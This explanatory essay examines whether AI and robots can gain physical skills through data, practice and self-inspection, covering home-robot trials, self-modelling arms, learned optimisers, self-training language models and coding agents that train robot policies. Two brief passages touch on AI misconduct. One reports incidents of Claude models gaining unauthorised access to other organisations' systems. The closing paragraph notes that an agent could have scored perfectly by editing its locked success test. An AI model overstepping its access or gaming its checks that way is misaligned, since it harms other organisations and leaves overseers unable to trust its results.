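Data from people can replace some of the practice by robots. In September 2026, the company Figure tested a model called Helix 2.5 on humanoid robots in 30 homes they had never entered. The robots had to tidy a living room, fold towels or make a bed. *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* (Salvador, 2026) reports that they completed 56 percent of the trials, compared with 9 percent for a model that had not learned from Figure's recordings of human behaviour. A Chinese news report, *Figure 让机器人第一次空手进陌生人家* (凤凰网, 2026), gives the count as 237 successes in 420 trials. It adds that Helix 2.5 matched the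 success rate its predecessor had reached at a single familiar site, using half as much data to adapt to the tasks.

The test was strict in some ways. According to 华尔街见闻's *Figure租了30套房*, the robot had to put away all 13 to 15 toys to pass the tidying task, and a trial failed if a person had to step in for safety. But Figure had already trained the robot on the three chores elsewhere, so only the homes and objects were new to it. The article also reports that Figure adds about 35 minutes of recorded human behaviour to its collection every second, which works out to about 50,000 hours a day.

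Information about a task and information about a body can come from different places. MoveTheNeedle.news' *Physical Intelligence* (2026) describes an experiment in which that company's π0.7 model folded clothes with two industrial arms, although it had been trained on folding only with much smaller robots. The model had used the industrial arms for other jobs, so it had to combine what it had learned about the arms with what it had learned about folding. Self-inspection might make this sort of step easier, but both pieces of information had come from real robots.

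Robots for particular workplaces still need data from those workplaces. Physical Intelligence's *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026) announces a service that lets customers upload data from their own robots and adapt the company's models to those robots. By July 2026, Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 2 could control a whole humanoid, but its dexterity still lagged (Constantin, 2026, *Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 2 controls whole humanoids*). Google DeepMind followed it in November with a more dexterous and reliable version, which Parada (2026, *Gemini Robotics 2.5*) calls the company's most capable model of this kind.

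### Learning what a body does

Under the data-processing inequality, a robot's body counts as part of the environment. A controller's weights don't contain information about the length of the robot's arm unless that information came from data or design. Several research groups have built robots that learn models of their own bodies. These robots learn in a different way from the unlocked brain, although articles often call them self-aware, which can make them sound like examples of it.

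*A self-aware robot taught itself how to use its body* (Rao, 2022) describes a robot arm that Boyuan Chen, Hod Lipson of Columbia University and their colleagues surrounded with five video cameras. As the arm moved, a neural network learned from the images the arm's shape and where each movement would take it. After about three hours of training, the arm could use the network to touch a nearby sphere. The arm could make only four kinds of movement, while a human body can make hundreds.

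MIT's Neural Jacobian Fields use a similar method on bodies that are hard to describe with equations, such as a soft hand driven by air. MIT CSAIL's *Robots that know themselves* explains that the robot makes random movements while several cameras record it. A network learns the robot's three-dimensional shape and how each point on it responds to the motors. The system can then control the robot using a single camera, updating about 12 times a second.

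A Jacobian is a table of how far something moves for a small change in each command:

movement of a point ≈ *J* × change in motor commands

Suppose one unit of motor A moves a robot's fingertip 2 millimetres right, and one unit of motor B moves it 1 millimetre right and 3 millimetres up. To move the fingertip 5 millimetres right and 3 up, the robot uses one unit of B, which supplies all the upward movement and 1 millimetre of the rightward movement, and two units of A, which supply the other 4 millimetres. The distances each motor produces are different for each point and change as the hand bends, so the network has to predict them from what the camera sees.

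Neither system reads its own weights or activations to learn about its body. A separate computer given the same pictures and record of motor commands could learn the same model, so neither system has privileged access to facts about its body.

A body model and self-inspection could still be useful together. When an arm misses its target, the cause may be a bad command or a bent joint. A robot that recorded its commands could check whether its arm had moved as the body model predicted. If it had, the command was wrong. If it hadn't, the robot should examine its arm before changing its policy.

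According to MIT CSAIL, engineers must currently repeat the training for each robot. The system tracks a finger's position visually but can't sense touch or measure how hard the finger presses, so it does less well at tasks that involve a lot of contact.

### Can cameras replace touch?

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who has built humanoids since the 1990s, thinks current robots won't become dexterous, mainly because they lack touch. In *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, he criticises companies that train robots mostly on video of people's hands. The skin on the inside of a human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors, including around 1,000 in each fingertip, and sensors in the muscles and tendons measure stretch and force. Video doesn't directly record the signals from any of these sensors.

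Brooks describes an experiment from Roland Johansson's laboratory in Sweden. A woman took a match from a box and lit it in seven seconds. When she tried again with numb fingertips, she repeatedly failed to pick up a match, fumbled with the one she finally picked up, and took about four times as long.

Brooks also gives a historical reason to doubt that more data will solve the problem. Engineers had spent decades learning to record and transmit speech and pictures for people before neural networks learned from those recordings. Writing had done the same for language. There is no comparable way to record a touch and play it back to someone else. He argues that it is probably foolish to expect a machine to learn dexterity from enormous amounts of data that leave out touch, the important part.

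Brooks makes a strong argument about what current training data contain, and the data-processing inequality partly supports it. If the data carry no information about how firmly a hand gripped something, inspecting the weights cannot recover it. But video may carry more of this information than Brooks allows. For example, it can show bread bending under a knife or an object slipping against the fingers.

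Physical Intelligence's results suggest that this indirect information is often enough. In Nautilus' *Why Robots Still Can't Do Science* (2026), Holson says he chose tasks he thought needed force feedback, such as spreading peanut butter, or many-fingered hands, such as using a key. Physical Intelligence's robots did them with ordinary cameras and simple pincers. Holson concluded that useful manipulation will be "a data collection problem—not an invention problem" if vision keeps proving good enough for harder tasks.

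The woman with numb fingertips also lit the match eventually. Some people with hook prostheses, which give almost no sense of touch, can weld and do farm work. Touch therefore seems to make many tasks faster and more reliable without being essential to all of them. It could still improve considerably on the 52 percent success rate.

Other roboticists in the Nautilus article are more doubtful. Ken Goldberg of the University of California, Berkeley, says researchers are not even close to reproducing human dexterity. Nathan Lepora of the University of Bristol is impressed by some camera-based robots but calls it unsafe to bet everything on vision, partly because he has not seen these robots use tools properly.

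Figure, one of the companies that Brooks criticised, has since added touch sensors to its robots' fingertips. According to Figure's *Introducing Helix 02*, the policy combines the sensor readings with camera images and joint positions. Figure trained a low-level controller in the same robot entirely in simulation, across more than 200,000 parallel environments. The company therefore seems to use simulated practice where a simulator is good enough and to add sensors where cameras miss something.

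Some skills require new information each time they are used. The Nautilus article describes Grace Chahyadinata, a graduate student who has implanted tiny lenses in the brains of hundreds of mice. She uses landmarks on the skull to find her target, but every skull is slightly different, so she adjusts by what she sees and feels. She has trouble explaining these adjustments to a student she is training. An AI might one day find a rule for them in the weights of a robot that had learned the operation. It would still have to examine each new mouse, because no record of earlier operations could contain the shape of that animal's skull.

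### Being in the world

The philosopher Ragnar Fjelland takes the need for contact with the world much further, arguing that computers cannot acquire general intelligence like that of humans, even with deep learning and huge amounts of data. His paper *Why general artificial intelligence will not be realized* (2020) revives Hubert Dreyfus's argument that computers are not in the world. People acquire much of their tacit knowledge by growing up with a body and taking part in a culture, and computers do neither.

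If Fjelland means that a computer needs some source of information about the world, the data-processing inequality supports his claim. But a robot that pushes a cart, sees it move and changes its next push has such a source. Fjelland could reply that the robot still lacks a childhood and a culture. Those may matter for understanding a joke or judging when a driver's pause means "go ahead", but it is hard to see why balancing a pole or turning a key would require them. His argument is therefore much stronger against a computer that only processes text than against a robot that learns by acting.

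A recent argument runs in the opposite direction, from intelligence to physical skill. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, argues that AI able to do people's cognitive work could also do physical work, because the machinery it would need is fairly easy to build. A related argument from July 2026 deals directly with tacit knowledge. It has roughly four steps:

1. Remote workers rely on tacit knowledge too, so an AI that could do all remote work would have to be good at acquiring it.
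2. People can operate cranes, drones and robot arms from a distance, and someone new to the controls often becomes passable within hours and proficient within months.
3. An AI with similar abilities could learn to do the same.
4. Many copies could practise at once, on real machines or in simulators, and then share what they had learned.

This is a plausible account of how a general AI could acquire physical skills, and recent robots make it more plausible. It is weakest when it moves from remote work to manual work. An office worker's tacit knowledge often leaves traces in messages, documents and corrections, which an AI can study. But the force needed to seat a stiff connector may not be recorded anywhere until a machine with the right sensors tries it. An AI that is good at learning needs fewer attempts, but it still needs that measurement.

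The argument also gives no support to the idea that an AI could learn physical skills through self-inspection. The AI it describes learns to operate robots by practising, simulating and copying, and these methods would work just as well if the AI had no idea how its own network functioned. Better self-knowledge might help it choose what to practise, but so might an ordinary record of its mistakes.

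Even on this optimistic view, some work would take longer to automate. The hardest cases include threading floppy cables through a machine and fastening a connector that nobody can see. A person fastens the hidden connector by feel, pushing the plug around until it catches. An AI with a camera outside the cabinet would have almost no information about whether the plug was aligned, so it would need a touch sensor on its gripper or a connector that was easier for a machine to fit.

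## Do current systems only optimise the setups people give them?

The sceptic's second claim is that present deep networks optimise whatever setup people give them, and if the setup is bad, they fail until a person repairs it. For example, an engineer who sees that a robot needs a touch sensor can fit one, but the robot's policy can neither detect that the sensor is missing nor add it, because training only adjusts the policy's weights to score better with the sensors it has.

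In ordinary training, the network itself does only optimise the setup people give it. The one-weight steering network, for example, never received the slope that gradient descent used to change its weight, so it had no information about how it was learning. People also chose the error measure, the examples and the step size, and the network had no influence over those choices.

### The case against deep learning in 2023

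Sublime (2024) develops this view further in *The AI Race* and concludes that deep networks are a poor basis for general AI. Sublime submitted the paper in August 2023, when GPT-4 was among the newest systems, and some of its arguments are now outdated.

A language model can connect to other systems by writing programs for other software to run. Sublime argues that a network's inputs and outputs have a fixed format, that changing the format means training again from scratch, and that it is therefore "absolutely impossible" for such an AI to connect to systems it was not meant to use. But *Project Fetch* (Ilie, Freeman and Troy, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 wrote code that connected it to a robot dog's camera and laser scanner. Anthropic has also described four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems.

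Sublime also argues that training needs an objective with a slope at every point, which is hard to write for complicated tasks. Reinforcement learning mostly avoids this problem, because engineers can penalise a robot for falling without calculating the penalty's slope.

A third argument is about self-training, in which a system improves by practising against itself. Sublime predicts that each round will help less than the last while the architecture stays the same, and claims that any change of architecture means training the network from scratch. The second claim is too strong, since vision-language-action models build on networks that have already learned from text and images. Retraining from scratch also takes much less computation for a small robot policy than for a large language model.

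Sublime's best evidence is AlphaStar, a 2019 program that beat top players at the video game StarCraft II. At first it could play only one of the game's three races, and only on maps it knew, whereas even a weak human player can cope with a new map. AlphaStar couldn't detect this gap and arrange to practise on other maps, so its developers had to. The question is whether newer systems can do any of this themselves.

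### A network that can change all its weights

Researchers were trying to give networks control over their own learning long before AlphaStar. In 1993, Jürgen Schmidhuber's *A 'Self-Referential' Weight Matrix* described a network that can read and change every one of its own weights. Each connection has a binary address, so ten outputs are enough to address 1,024 connections. To read a weight, the network outputs its address and receives the value through a special input. It uses other outputs to choose a weight to change and set the size of the change. The network also receives its own errors as input.

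Suppose such a network is steering the bicycle with a weight of 1. The bicycle leans by 2 degrees, the network steers by 2 degrees, and the error input shows that it should have steered by 4 degrees more. If the network has learned to divide the error by the lean and add the result to the weight, it gets

1 + 4/2 = 3

This is the right answer, reached in one step, whereas gradient descent had reached only 1.8. Nobody would have to program this rule, because the network could in principle discover it. The network could then change the rule too, since the rule is also stored in its weights.

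Schmidhuber called the design a thought experiment. It needed a lot of computation, and training could easily get stuck at a poor solution. Gradient descent still had to find the initial weights. In the bicycle example, somebody also had to supply the correct steering angle.

Irie, Schlag and colleagues (2022), in *A Modern Self-Referential Weight Matrix That Learns to Modify Itself*, built a practical version. Their network doesn't look up weights one by one. It uses its weights as a memory that returns a value for each "key", and at every step it generates a key, a replacement value and a learning rate. In the simplest case, the update is

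new value = old value + learning rate × (replacement value − old value)

If the memory returns 2 degrees of steering for some key, a replacement of 6 degrees with a learning rate of 0.5 will make it return 4 degrees for that key next time. The network updates the weights that generate the keys, replacements and learning rates in the same way, so it can also change how it updates itself.

Irie and colleagues trained a self-modifying network on six video games and tested it on new levels. It scored 20.0 on average, compared with 15.3 for a version that couldn't modify itself. A more conventional design, in which one network changes the weights of another, scored 18.6, and the difference between this and 20.0 is smaller than the typical spread between tests. The self-modifying network's changes were also temporary, because it went back to its starting weights at the end of each game.

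Irie and colleagues found that the learning rates the network generated all lay between 0.50 and 0.65, but they could conclude little else from them. The network had write access to itself and made useful changes that its designers couldn't explain. Nothing in the experiment suggests that the network could explain them either, so the result doesn't support premise 3, the claim that an AI can understand what it reads.

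### Learning rules that people did not write

Another approach keeps the same network but replaces gradient descent's fixed formula with a second network. This learned optimiser receives the slope for each weight and a record of earlier slopes, and outputs the change to make to that weight. It therefore has the information that the sceptic says a network lacks.

Learned optimisers used to be unreliable and to need a lot of computation to train. VeLO, from 2022, took 4,000 months on Google's AI chips to train, and it didn't work well on models with more than 600 million weights. *Celo2* (Moudgil, Knyazev and Belilovsky, 2026) produced a learned optimiser in 4.5 hours of GPU time by training it on small networks that classified 8-by-8-pixel images. The optimiser could then train a language model with 1.3 billion weights at least as well as AdamW, a standard hand-designed optimiser. It also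 did about as well as AdamW at training programs to play Atari games by reinforcement learning, which is closer to training a robot.

Two later systems were also trained on small tasks and then worked on larger ones. *Efficient Long-Horizon Learning for Learned Optimization* (2026) describes optimisers that were trained on networks with a single layer of 32 neurons and then beat AdamW on models with hundreds of millions of weights. The optimiser in *Lightweight and Versatile Learned Optimization by Recombination of Gradient History* (2026) has only 37,389 weights and can train several kinds of network that were not in its own training tasks.

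These optimisers succeed without understanding the networks they train. A slope only shows whether a slightly larger weight would reduce the error. Celo2 applies the same small rule to a language model and an Atari player, with no information about what either is for. People still choose its step size, and Moudgil and colleagues tried seven values for most of their tests.

At Google DeepMind, Oh, Kemaev and colleagues (2025) used a program to discover a rule for reinforcement learning. Engineers normally write a formula that turns an agent's rewards and predictions into changes to its policy. Oh and colleagues replaced the formula with a network whose weights were random, so the rule was random at first. Many agents then learned with it, each in its own game. An outer program measured how well they performed and adjusted the rule so that agents using it would do better.

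After being learned from 57 Atari games, the rule could train agents in new games, and it matched or beat the best existing rules on several benchmarks. Adding more varied games improved it further. The agents also made predictions whose meaning nobody had specified, and some of these came to indicate that a large reward was coming. Cook had wanted a computer to find for itself the quantity that a cyclist should attend to, and this is a step in that direction. But the rule is a way of learning from rewards, and people still chose what to reward.

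*How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?* (2025) compares several ways of discovering such rules and suggests that many of them would benefit from a language model that proposes changes. Language models can also propose changes to their own training.

### A model that writes its own study notes

*Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger, Pari and colleagues, 2025) describes a system called SEAL, in which a language model writes the material for its own next round of training. The paper compares the model to a student who rewrites lecture notes before an exam.

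In one test, the model reads a passage and writes a list of its implications. Gradient descent trains the model on the passage and this list, and the model then answers questions without seeing the passage again. The researchers repeat this with different lists and train the model to write more lists like the ones that led to good answers.

Before any training, the model answered 32.7 percent of the questions correctly, and training on the passage alone raised this to only 33.5 percent. Adding the model's first attempts at notes to the training material raised it to 39.7 percent. After the model learned which notes worked, it scored 47.0 percent, slightly more than the 46.3 percent it scored with notes by GPT-4.1, a much larger model.

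The data-processing inequality implies that the notes could contain no information about the subject beyond what was in the passage or the model's weights. The improvement came from putting that information into a form that gradient descent could use more easily. This fits the moderate version of the unlocked-brain argument, in which an AI develops a skill from information it has but can't yet use.

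But the model found the better form by trying things and getting a score, not by studying its weights. Zweiger and colleagues say the weights can't feasibly be put in the model's context. Each try took 30 to 45 seconds because the system had to train and test a whole model. As the model learned more passages, it gradually forgot earlier ones.

In another test, the model chose settings for its own training on visual puzzles, such as the learning rate and whether to rotate or flip the examples. It then answered correctly 72.5 percent of the time, up from 20 percent before it had learned to choose. A configuration designed by people scored 100 percent, although the researchers had picked puzzles that were solvable with the right settings.

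| System | What it reads | What it changes | What stays fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schmidhuber's network | Its weights and errors | Any of its weights | Architecture, error measure and the procedure that sets its initial weights |
| Irie and colleagues' network | Its inputs and values stored in its weights | All the weights in its self-modifying layers | Architecture, rewards and initial weights |
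| Celo2 | Another network's slopes | That network's weights | Objective, data and its own weights once trained |
| Oh and colleagues' rule | Agents' predictions and rewards | How the agents learn | Games, rewards and the outer program |
| SEAL | A passage or some example puzzles | Its own training data and some settings | The test, the available tools and gradient descent |

Only Schmidhuber's network, a thought experiment, was meant to look up its individual weights. The systems people have built and tested change how learning happens but don't examine what a network has learned.

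### AI that sets up a robot's training

None of those experiments involved a robot, but since 2023 language models have also been designing robots' training. That year, Yecheng Jason Ma and colleagues built Eureka, which had GPT-4 write reward formulas for simulated robots and revise them based on the training results. Its rewards beat those of human experts on 83 percent of 29 tasks. A successor, DrEureka, also set how much properties such as friction varied in the simulator, and trained a policy that let a real robot dog walk on top of a yoga ball.

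By 2026, coding agents, which are language models that write and run programs on their own, were doing more of the setup work. *Embodied First Exam* (2026) distinguishes between agents that write a program to control a robot and agents that train a policy for it. In both cases, the skill ends up outside the language model, in the program or the policy network.

Anthropic's robot-dog experiment tested the first kind. In August 2025, Anthropic randomly divided employees who were not roboticists into two teams, one with Claude and one without. Both teams completed four tasks, such as connecting to the dog's sensors. The team with Claude took 181 minutes, and the team without it took 361. Ilie and colleagues report that less than a year later, Claude Opus 4.7 did the same tasks by itself in under ten minutes. A researcher plugged in the laptop, typed the first instruction and approved Claude's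 commands.

Claude still couldn't get the dog to fetch a beach ball. Its program moved the dog behind the ball and knocked the ball towards the start, but with too little control. People steering the dog by hand could nudge the ball back after some practice, because they noticed when it rolled off course and adjusted their next push. The human teams also failed to write a program that did this, though a researcher with more robotics experience later managed it. None of the tasks involved training a new policy for the dog's motors, so the experiment shows that Claude could quickly learn to use a robot that could already walk.

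Agents of the second kind do train policies. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026) describes HARBOR, whose agents write the reward, the simulated task and the training scripts. The researchers tested the resulting policies on four real-robot tasks, ten times each. Policies trained in three of the simulators succeeded four to nine times out of ten, but those trained in a fourth, MJLab, succeeded at most twice, mainly because HARBOR had trouble finding physics settings that gave stable control there. Another system, RoboCoach, revises the reward and other training code. Its policies succeeded in 68 percent of real-robot trials, compared with 51 percent for reference policies prepared on the same budget.

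The most ambitious of these experiments moved the training itself onto real robots. Xiao, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *ENPIRE*, gave coding agents up to eight robot stations with two arms each. The tasks included pushing a T-shaped block into place, inserting pins into 4-millimetre holes and cutting a zip tie. The work had two stages:

1. The agents wrote programs to detect success, put the objects back after each attempt and keep the robot within safe limits. People gave them a few minutes of recorded successes and failures, and judged the results.
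2. The researchers locked those programs. The agents then worked without help, reading papers, choosing training methods, editing the training code and testing the policies on the robots.

The agents produced policies with a 99 percent success rate, but this allowed eight retries. If the attempts were independent, a policy that succeeded 44 percent of the time would do as well over eight attempts:

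1 − 0.56⁸ ≈ 0.99

The robot could respond to what had gone wrong in earlier attempts, so the attempts were not independent and the figure isn't comparable with a success rate for single attempts. Xiao and colleagues reasonably argue, though, that recovering from mistakes is part of dexterity.

Using eight robots cut the learning time for the pin task from more than an hour and a half to about 40 minutes, because each agent could test a different idea and copy what worked for the others. The computation needed rose faster than the number of robots.

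After the pin task, the researchers asked the agents to write down how their training methods had developed. Agents given these notes then reached a high success rate on a new task, fitting a graphics chip into its socket. This is a small example of machines putting part of a physical skill into words. But the notes were about how to train a policy, and the agents wrote them from a record of experiments, without having to work out what the policy's weights meant.

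One part of the experiment supports the sceptic. When the agents had to solve the block-pushing task by writing rules instead of training networks, all three succeeded in simulation, but two failed on the real robot, where friction and movement were less predictable. Although the agents could repair a policy's training themselves, the researchers responded to these failures by changing the agents' setup, encouraging them to combine different methods in later tasks.

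### AI-run research

The same kind of agent does research on AI. *Agent-Driven Autonomous Reinforcement Learning Research* (2026) describes the basic loop, in which an agent edits training code, runs a short experiment, checks the result and tries again. That agent worked on how a simulated four-legged robot walked. Besides adjusting settings, it had to deal with terrain and a simulator that had trouble starting.

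Anthropic gives a stronger example in a summary that accompanies Ilie and colleagues' report. It had Claude train other models, without help, to do better on public benchmarks for ten categories of alignment failure, in which a model behaves differently from how its developers want. Claude found a fix for all ten without making the models less capable. Repairing a badly trained network therefore no longer requires a person.

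*The Goodhart Singularity* (Reed, 2026) makes a newer version of the sceptical argument that allows for all this. Reed accepts that AI may soon automate AI research, but argues that systems improve only at what they can practise, and that a data centre contains few real problems to practise on. The title refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Reed argues that AIs that improved themselves against benchmarks would get better at benchmarks, but couldn't tell from the inside whether they had improved at anything else.

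Reed compares this to preparing for Twilight Imperium, a board game that lasts about twelve hours. Reed spends weeks planning each game, but the plan is useless within about five minutes. Reed also points out that Claude writes well about the card game Dominion but isn't great at playing it, because it learned from what people wrote rather than from playing to win.

Reed is probably right about practice when it comes to physical skill, because of the data-processing inequality. Simulations don't remove the problem, as HARBOR's trouble with MJLab shows.

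But Reed's worry about measures is weaker for many physical skills than for winning an election or running a company, because a robot can often check the result itself, such as whether a pin is in its hole or a bicycle has fallen over. In this respect, inserting pins is more like mathematics, where Claude worked largely on its own for 11 days to produce a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. The worry still applies when success depends on style or on other people's reactions. A result that is easy to check can also be a poor target, as staying upright was for Cook's simulated bicycle.

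### What trial and measurement can replace

Fahmi and colleagues had to fix the training of their jumping policy themselves by raising the ring around the robot in stages. Today a coding agent with the same simulator could plausibly find that fix by trying several ring heights and schedules and keeping the best. This would work without the agent diagnosing what had gone wrong inside the policy or the policy having any information about itself.

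According to the unlocked-brain argument, self-understanding should produce this kind of improvement. If trial and measurement can produce it too, the advantage of self-understanding is that it requires fewer trials. Suppose a training setup has ten settings, each with two options, and one run takes an hour. Trying all 1,024 combinations would take about 43 days on one machine. If the agent could find out from the policy's activations that only three settings mattered, it would need only eight runs. But the agent might learn the same thing from ordinary training logs, so self-inspection helps only if it saves more trials than reading the logs would.

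The sceptic is still right that ordinary networks have no access to how they are learning, and that the systems that do control some of their learning show little sign of understanding it. But the same is true of children, who also didn't decide that falling should hurt, and they still learn to ride bicycles. A machine with a fixed learning rule may therefore still be able to acquire a skill, though the fixed rule is a reason to doubt that it did so by understanding itself.

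People also still decide what counts as success in every system described here, so this part of the claim holds. This isn't entirely a limitation of the machines, because the agents that trained the pin-inserting robots helped write the test of success before the researchers locked it. Without the lock, an agent could have reached a perfect score by editing the test instead of training the robots to insert the pins.
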